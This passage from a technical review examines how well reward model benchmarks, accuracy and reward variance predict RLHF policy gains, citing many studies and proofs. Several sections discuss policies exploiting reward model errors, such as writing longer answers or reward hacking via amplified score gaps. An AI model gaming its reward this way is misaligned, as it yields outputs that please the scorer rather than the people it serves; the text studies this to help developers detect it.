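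That contrast depends a good deal on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy was a fair guide among those six, which were all versions of two Qwen3 models, but it did not predict the one failure that developers would most want to foresee.

The smaller model's results also suggest that raising accuracy does not necessarily improve the policy. Training Qwen3-8B to give correct verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it supervised scored 57.6 on average, compared with 58.1 for the policy supervised by the untrained version. When Qwen3-8B was rewarded only for getting both the verdict and the reason right, the policy it supervised scored 59.7.

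The fidelity score has weaknesses too. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the reference explanations and also graded the models' explanations against them. Its agreement with human annotators was good but was checked on only 53 cases. The explanation a model writes may not reflect what drove its verdict. The test also works only for generative reward models, since ordinary ones output a number with no reasons to check.

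### The studies that opened the question

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues built ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data. They used each in turn as the gold reward model, a stand-in for the true reward, and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the copy's accuracy with how much of the available improvement a policy optimized against it achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that higher accuracy always went with greater improvement. But reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

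They also worked out what accuracy would predict in an ideal case. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise. If $a$ is its accuracy on random pairs, the true reward gained for each extra point of score is then, on average,

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

In the experiments, accuracy alone did not predict how the true reward would change. With one gold reward model, the true reward barely fell as best-of-N searched through more answers. With another, it fell for nearly every copy, even though accuracies were similar in both cases. Accuracy would be all a developer needed to know if half of any gain in score were always real at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%, but the results did not fit this pattern.

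Wen and colleagues describe the correlation as weak, though 0.61 is moderate by most standards. The design probably makes accuracy look more informative than it is, because the ten reward models differed mainly in random label noise. Off-the-shelf reward models also differ in systematic biases that a policy can exploit, such as favoring long answers. However, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they may exaggerate how much goes wrong in ordinary training.

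Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model much smaller than today's, to answer ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and stopped training these at different points to get accuracies from 44% to 77%.

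This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Three other reward models, with accuracies of about 70%, 78% and 71%, scored the finished policies. These accuracies are almost the same as those of the best reward models under test, so a low score could easily have been a scoring error. The researchers also selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, which makes a chance finding more likely. They acknowledge that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture. The experiment is some evidence that properties of a reward model besides accuracy matter, but it is not a good reason to choose a less accurate one.

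Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to avoid the problem of unreliable judges. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, and used each to label a preference dataset of 8,000 prompts with 16 answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained that model on each dataset with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Users cast 12,190 votes.

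The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, against 1178 for the original model, which means it would beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original. One of these four had 20 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same family produced the third-best policy. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores.

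Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did much better. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, labelled by Chatbot Arena votes. The other has 2,555 prompts with automatically checkable answers, each with 32 attempts from a single model. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness.

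With only nine reward models, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The conditions were also favourable, because the benchmark pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The reward models behind the top two policies came from the first author's earlier work. And since DPO trained on a fixed dataset, no policy could generate new answers during training and be rewarded for the ones its reward model overscored. This could happen in the experiments by Lai and colleagues, where the PPE scores of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were 0.1 points apart.

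### When benchmarks predict the outcome

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of benchmarks. Its benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures and tests commonsense knowledge, values, safety and language. Strong models wrote the good answers from the right cultural reference material, and a wider range of models wrote the bad answers from mismatched material.

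Researchers trained a Llama-based 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO 17 times, each time with a different reward model, and tested the resulting policies on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores (a correlation of at least 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of the general-purpose RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

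This study is stronger than most of the others because it includes seventeen online training runs. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests and also helped write the benchmark's prompts, which could inflate the agreement between the benchmark and those tests, but the third test has fixed correct answers. CARB most likely succeeded because it measures the same thing as the final tests. A developer who wants a culturally knowledgeable policy learns a lot from a reward model's accuracy on cultural questions, but little from its accuracy on translated general questions.

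Results for other specialised benchmarks are similar but much weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can favour answers that suit a particular user. Its rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance, though the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, using four reward models and three kinds of task.

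General-purpose benchmarks have been poor at predicting which of several good reward models will train the best policy. In one comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the eight strongest reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO finished within 1.2 points of each other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

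A benchmark is useful for ruling out reward models that lack a basic skill the policy will need, such as telling working code from broken code. But if two reward models are both good, a lead of a point or two on a general leaderboard is almost no help in predicting which will train the better policy.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

Developers can get a more relevant figure in a few days by building a small benchmark from their own policy and prompts:

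1. Draw about 200 prompts at random from the planned rollout prompts, and keep them out of the reward model's training data.
2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current policy, with the temperature, length limit and system prompt planned for training.
3. Split the four answers into two pairs, which gives 400 pairs in total. Have people choose the better answer in each without seeing the scores, and set ties aside. Where an automatic check exists, use it instead.
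4. Compute the reward model's accuracy, both overall and for each type of prompt, and compare it with the published figure.

With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. That is enough to detect a reward model's drop from a published accuracy of 85% to 70% on these pairs, but not to distinguish 70% from 72%. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 80 pairs and one is right on 50 of them, that model leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4.

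Some drop from the published figure is normal, because two answers from the same policy tend to be closer in quality than answers from different models and so are harder to rank. On the part of PPE where both answers come from one model, the best reward model averaged 69% and most of the others averaged between 60% and 64%. Careless labelling also lowers the figure. If a reward model is right 80% of the time and the labels are right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, its measured accuracy is 71%. Having the same people label 100 of the published benchmark's pairs will show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

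Where a reward model's mistakes fall matters more than its overall accuracy. Shang and colleagues found that versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their harm to training usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, though sometimes still weakly. If the reward model does no better than chance on one type of prompt, that is a reason to leave those prompts out or find another reward model, even if the average looks fine. Reading the mistakes with the largest score gaps also helps. If the reward model nearly always errs towards the longer or more confident answer, the policy will probably learn to write that way.

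The evidence is better for using the planned prompts than for using the policy's own answers. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, accuracy became less predictive as they rewrote more of the test prompts. CARB's advantage over M-RewardBench also supports using the planned prompts.

Changing the source of the answers made less difference. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's original answers with answers from the model they were about to train, the correlation between reward model accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, while the correlation for best-of-N fell from 0.75 to 0.64. For PPO, the most informative pairs contain a very good answer and a middling one, so a test full of obviously bad answers would waste labels.

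The test describes only the current policy. Where answers can be checked automatically, developers can keep measuring throughout training, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their reward model, built by their own company, estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models, then compared its estimates with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. The estimates remained well calibrated on ordinary problems. When they trained the policy only on problems the starting model usually failed, the average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

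When answers can't be checked automatically, best-of-N sampling gives a rough preview of how training will go. You can sample 32 answers to each prompt, take the one the reward model scores highest, and ask people to compare it with another of the 32 chosen at random. If people prefer the random answer more often, training on that reward model will probably make the policy worse. Picking the best of 32 moves the distribution of answers by about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, which Frick and colleagues say is similar to the shift in PPO training. On a coding benchmark, they found that many reward models' picks started getting worse as the number of answers grew.

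## Checking that the scores separate the policy's own answers

A reward model may rank the policy's answers correctly and still hardly improve the policy, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If all the answers a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, none scores much above the baseline and the updates are tiny. Developers can check these gaps before training, using the same sampled answers they collect to measure accuracy.

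### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r_\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r_\theta(x,y) - V_\theta(\pi \mid x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $V_\theta(\pi \mid x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. Accuracy depends only on the signs of these gaps, while variance depends only on their sizes. Variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, because an answer the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to it.

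Suppose a policy writes two answers with equal probability, and the reward model gives the better one a higher score. The better answer's logit initially grows at a quarter of the score gap, which is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the gradient is 100 times smaller with the smaller gap.

The KL penalty stays just as strong when the reward gap between two answers is small. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by $\exp(\text{gap}/0.05)$. For a gap of 1, this factor is about 485 million, so the policy almost always writes the better answer. For a gap of 0.01, the factor is only 1.22, which raises the better answer's share from 50% to about 55%. More training would not help, because 55% is already the optimum.

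When score gaps are small, the optimal policy's gain in average score is roughly the reward variance divided by $\beta$. In the example, this gives a gain of 0.0005, close to the exact figure of 0.000498. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in small-scale experiments, where the gain over a matched policy trained by supervised fine-tuning tracked reward variance divided by regularisation strength.

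### Three theorems about slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove three results about how long training takes. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average true reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $D$ the set of training prompts, then

$$t_\gamma \ge c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r_\theta \mid x)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

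The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If $c$ stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long. To establish this minimum, the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, since otherwise the gradient could grow quickly once training began.

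The bound gives only a minimum training time, and real training can take longer. In the two-answer example, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.01 cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000. This raises the theorem's minimum time about 22-fold, but training is initially 100 times slower. The bound also doesn't imply that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) offers some support for that claim, proving that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward model's score and may not carry over to the true reward.

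The second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, because the model can order every answer correctly while squeezing all the scores into a tiny range. Training with a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if the model scores one truly good answer $y$ much higher than everything else. The time needed then grows only in proportion to $1/\pi_0(y)$. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it is not a reason to choose an inaccurate reward model.

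According to the third theorem, different policies need different reward models. Suppose a maths problem has two excellent answers, a long worked solution and a short proof. One reward model gives a high score only to the worked solution, and another only to the short proof. A policy that often writes the worked solution and almost never the short proof will improve quickly with the first reward model, but the second gives nearly everything the policy writes the same low score. The result is reversed for a policy with the opposite habits. In the theorem's proof, all the policies start with the same true reward, so a better starting point does not explain the difference.

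These theorems simplify training in two ways. The second and third assume a tabular policy, in which every answer has its own adjustable logit, so learning about one answer doesn't generalize to similar ones. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Low reward variance is probably more of a problem in practice, because sampling noise can easily drown out a tiny gradient. The second and third theorems show only that such reward models exist, not that they are common.

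Best-of-N sampling doesn't need scores that are far apart, because picking the top answer requires only the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. A best-of-32 test before training can therefore show that a reward model picks bad answers, but not that its scores are too close together to train on.

### An experiment with controlled reward models

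To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a strong published reward model, as the gold reward model and trained five other reward models on preference pairs it labelled. Across the five, the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's original answers.

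A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserved every ranking but made the gaps between scores on those prompts almost zero.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
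| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, the researchers sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. The total variance is then 1, so each figure in the table is roughly the share of the variance between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy learn which answer to a given prompt is better.

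*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with the labels overall and still separate answers to the same prompt only weakly. Measures that mix prompts together can hide this weakness. The paper tested best-of-N selection and extends the point to RLHF only by analogy.

Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with RLOO, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and two answers per prompt. The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model even beat training on the gold reward model directly. Across the six reward models, the correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch were:

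| Measured before training | Correlation with true reward gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy (both kinds) | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy come partly from the experiment's design, because the most accurate reward model was also the one with deliberately compressed scores.

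In longer runs, the imperfect reward models lost their early advantage over the gold reward model. The true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited scoring errors. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but not on the policy's own were especially prone to this. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. High variance in the reward scores therefore makes the policy change quickly, but the reward model has to be accurate for the true reward to keep rising.

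With six reward models, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.98. In four further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, variance correlated more weakly with true reward gain, at 0.26 to 0.41. The lowest figure came from a setting in which the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance barely distinguished them. Averaging variance with accuracy gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 in three of these experiments and 0.29 in the other. There is fairly good evidence that very low variance slows training, but much weaker evidence that variance can be used to pick the best of several ordinary reward models.

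### Public reward models with different policies

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on six policies, three with 1 billion parameters and three with about 3 billion. The table shows the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
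| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

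The best reward model changed with the policy, as the third theorem suggests. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for the Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers fine-tuned themselves and worst for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Some of the other differences, such as the 0.003 between the top two for Pythia-1B, are too small to mean much. The RewardBench leader was best for four of the six policies, so the benchmark was somewhat useful here. But when the researchers repeated the Pythia-1B runs with GRPO, the leader produced a gain of only 0.067, about half of the 0.131 from GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

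High variance in a reward model's scores is not enough to ensure a large gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for all six policies, and training raised its scores the most each time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, at 64% to 68%, and it produced the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six.

Variance was also lower when the policy had already been through more training. With the same four reward models, it was about half as high for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as for the researchers' own fine-tuned version. A reward model that separated the answers well in an early round may therefore give a weaker signal later, even if it hasn't changed.

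### Which errors hurt, do nothing or help

Reward variance doesn't distinguish useful gaps from mistaken ones. Shang and colleagues, whose work on improbable and mediocre answers came up earlier, sort scoring errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad answer a higher score than the best answer, which can lead to reward hacking. A bad answer with only a middling score can also do harm if the policy writes it often, because training may get stuck on it.
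- **Benign errors** have little effect. Besides errors on improbable answers, they include most errors on answers that score below the policy's average, because training pushes those answers down anyway.
- **Beneficial errors** give low scores to mediocre answers that would otherwise hold up training.

Measuring variance only before training can lead to choosing a reward that trains the policy more slowly. In the setting where Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can stall training, the true reward starts with higher variance than the erroneous reward that avoids the stall. The true reward's variance collapses later, once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time.

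A real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, stalled in a similar way when asked to follow two instructions at once. In one case, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When the policy received half a point for each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it received a point only for following both, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. Rewarding only complete success keeps the policy from settling on a mediocre answer, but the policy can then learn only if it succeeds by chance often enough.

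The same work proposes harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some mistakes that are probably benign. Take a prompt with a preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$, and let $\bar V_\theta(x)$ be the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from 10 samples. The measure is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \Pr\Big[\max_k r_\theta(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r_\theta(x,y^+),\, \bar V_\theta(x)\big\}\Big]$$

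A wrong ranking therefore counts as a mistake only if some rejected answer scores at least as high as the policy's average. To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The published results give these rank correlations with the gain in true reward:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Gain with InternLM2-1.8B | Gains with the other 12 reward models |
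|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved on ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies but made almost no difference for the others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were nearly identical because the untrained model's average score was so low that almost no rejected answer fell below it. Weighting mistakes by how likely the policy was to write the answers did not consistently help. Both kinds of accuracy were much less predictive when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

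The results for InternLM2-1.8B, a small public reward model, are more worrying than the weak correlations. It produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, but badly damaged two other policies. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to the original less than 1% of the time. Yet the reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, sixth of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that improved the policy. Developers could not have predicted the damage from either measure, so a short trial run is still necessary even when the scores are good.

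### What to check before and during training

The 200 prompts and 800 answers from the accuracy test described earlier are enough for a useful check. The figure to compute is the variance of the reward model's four scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts and divided by the variance of all 800 scores. In Razin and colleagues' tests of public reward models, comparable figures ranged from about 0.25 to 0.64. There is no established threshold, but a figure of 0.05 would be a reason to investigate.

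It also helps to break the result down by type of prompt, because an average can hide a group of prompts with almost no spread. Accuracy on the same answers is needed too, since random scores would also have plenty of variance. The last check is to compare the typical gap between scores with the KL coefficient $\beta$, using the scores the training code will receive. If the gap is much smaller than $\beta$, even the optimal policy will barely differ from the reference policy.

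Multiplying all the scores by a constant, such as 100, increases their variance, but it has the same effect on the objective as dividing the KL penalty by that constant on every prompt. It also amplifies sampling noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the trends. They suggest training the reward model to leave larger margins between answers, or sampling more answers per prompt to estimate the gradient better, but they leave open which method is best.

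GRPO rescales scores automatically because it calculates each answer's advantage by dividing its difference from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the best answer's advantage is 1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. With RLOO, the best answer would be 0.01 above its baseline in the first case and 1 above it in the second.

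This rescaling helps if the 0.01 reflects a real difference in quality, but it is dangerous if the difference is mostly error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this for a judge whose errors are independent and normally distributed. If the judge's errors are as large as the true spread, an answer that is truly one standard deviation better than the average of its group of eight gets an advantage with the wrong sign about 14% of the time. If the errors are five times the true spread, this happens about 42% of the time, and GRPO still makes a full-sized update.

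In image generation, reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and dividing by the spread of those scores magnifies the small differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model trained to recommend items, where the reward is the average vote of up to 40 people. Dividing by the spread can give one person's vote as much weight as a unanimous choice. One run diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a run with a different model and a control on length trained normally, and the paper treats the divergence as a worst case.

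One alternative is to divide by the spread of scores across the whole batch, so that a group with tiny gaps gets a small update. Another is to use Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this omission as the essential difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Both alternatives avoid turning negligible gaps into large updates, but neither creates a signal where the reward model has none.

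### Telling a stalled policy from a harmed one

A disappointing run can mean that the policy has hardly changed or that it has changed for the worse. These patterns help to tell the cases apart:

| What is happening | Reward model's score | KL divergence | Spread within prompts | People's choice between old and new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled from the start | Barely rises | Stays near zero | Low throughout | About even |
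| Stalled on mediocre answers | Rises, then levels off | Grows, then levels off | Collapses during training | New answers, but by no more as training continues |
| Following noise | Rises little or erratically | Keeps growing | Low before rescaling | About even, or old answers |
| Harmed by scoring errors | Keeps rising | Keeps growing | Can stay high | Old answers |

Developers can track the spread of scores with almost no extra work, because training already scores several answers to each prompt. *PAPO* (2026) did this for a policy trained on problems with right or wrong answers. As the policy's accuracy levelled off, the share of groups in which every answer to a prompt earned the same reward rose from about 40% to 69%. Those groups gave the policy no training signal. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so developers using one would need to count groups whose spread falls below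 some small value.

A policy that stalls from the start wastes compute but is nearly as safe as the one before it. The usual responses are to weaken the KL penalty, scale up the scores or train for longer. If the small gaps between scores are mostly error, any of these can make the policy worse, which fails the standard for safe improvement. It is safer to have people compare some of the answer pairs that the reward model barely separates. If they see no difference either, there is little to gain on those prompts. If they have clear preferences, the reward model is missing something and needs to be retrained on better data or replaced.

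## Choosing between a downloaded reward model and one built from your own policy

Developers who need a reward model can download a published one or train their own. Downloading is quick and gives a small team the benefit of preference data it could not afford to collect. Rufus-Air's developers, for example, used a published reward model. The alternative is a same-lineage reward model, which starts from the policy's own weights or those of a close relative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes how to make one from Gemma 9B, a Google model. The researchers copied the fine-tuned policy, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a new one that outputs a score, and trained the copy on comparisons.

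A training experiment in *RewardBench 2* provides the most direct evidence on this choice. The reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at best-of-N sampling, but training with them produced some of the worst policies. None of these reward models shared the policy's lineage.

### Seventeen reward models, one policy

The researchers trained 120 reward models and ran PPO with 17 of them. Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. This model averages 54.1 on nine tests from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. A version trained with DPO, on preference data also used to train the reward models, scores 60.3, which is a fair estimate of what PPO should be able to reach.

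The rollout prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data, and the KL coefficient was 0.05. All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer as the policy because mixing tokenizers complicates the training code. For each reward model, the paper reports the best checkpoint from runs with several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

Fourteen of the reward models started from Tulu models. Twelve of these started from the policy itself, and two from the finished Tulu 3 8B, which had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT. The other three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

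The reward models also differed in their preference data. Some were trained on one of two mixes, and others on both. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, on the same kinds of prompts as the rollouts. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs taken from existing datasets, with different prompts.

For best-of-N, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The seven best-of-N tests only partly overlap with the nine PPO tests, so the last two columns below are not comparable with each other.

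| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, Tulu mix or both mixes | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-Instruct-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

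The nine reward models in the top row improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points, while the Llama-based ones improved it by 0.4 to 2.3. One of the reward models with flipped labels scored 42.0 on the benchmark, but its policy reached 56.4, matching the best of the Llama-based group.

In the published scores, excluding the three reward models with flipped labels, benchmark scores correlate with PPO results at −0.72, and best-of-16 results correlate with PPO results at −0.54. These negative correlations come mainly from differences between groups. Among the nine reward models in the top row, a benchmark score of 50 was as good as one of 69.

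Some runs differ only in the reward model's base model. With both data mixes, the same learning rate and one pass through the data, the Tulu-based reward model scored 67.9 on the benchmark and its policy scored 60.4. Two Llama-based reward models scored higher on the benchmark, at 72.9 and 71.9, but their policies scored lower, at 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu mix alone, the policies from two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, and the policy from a Llama-based one scored 56.4.

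These runs also give a rough idea of the noise. Reward models with identical listed settings produced policies that differed by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another. The gaps of 3.1 to 5.9 points between the two base models are too large for this noise to explain. The effect of the preference data is less certain. With the same settings, the Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data produced a policy that scored 58.5, 1.9 points below the policy from the reward model trained on both mixes.

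The researchers repeated the low-scoring runs with a lower KL coefficient of 0.0325, and the gap remained. Their choice of benchmark didn't explain the gap either. The three Llama-based reward models scored higher than all nine in the top row on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the automatically checked part of PPE, and about level with the best of the nine on PPE's human votes.

### Why best-of-N gives the opposite answer

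Best-of-N chooses among N answers sampled from a fixed policy, so it can make any answer at most N times as likely. If the policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it.

The error bound from earlier makes the same point. For best-of-N, the factor by which it multiplies the reward model's error on the starting policy's answers is at most

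$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{2N-1}}$$

which is about 2.9 for 16 samples. A reward model that judges the starting policy's answers well can therefore do only limited damage.

PPO has no such limit. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a one-point lead is enough for the optimal policy to favour the one-in-a-million answer over all the others combined by 485 to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it keeps moving the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to score answers that the starting policy almost never wrote. Unlike best-of-N, PPO also depends on the size of the score gaps.

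The benchmark scores predicted best-of-N performance well, with a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. So a developer who wants a reward model only for picking answers, not for training, can reasonably download one from near the top of the leaderboard.

In the best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward models were better at ranking the answers Tulu 3 8B SFT already writes. So their problem in PPO must have been the size of their score gaps or how they scored the answers that appeared during training.

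### What might explain the gap

A reward model might favour the style of the model it was trained from. *RewardBench 2* tested this by collecting answers to 977 prompts from eight models and comparing how highly different reward models ranked each model's answers. All the reward models saw the same answers, so differences in answer quality cannot explain their disagreements. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers slightly higher than the others did, and Llama-based and Qwen-based ones similarly favoured their own base models. The preference was statistically significant and persisted when the reward models were separated by training data. Training on the Tulu mix, which includes answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, strengthened the preference for Tulu's answers.

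On this account, a Llama-based reward model rewards the Tulu policy for sounding like Llama Instruct, and the policy uses up its allowed KL divergence on changes in style. That could have contributed, but the reward model's preference for that style is slight. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is also a capable model, so it isn't obvious why sounding more like it should lower the score by five points.

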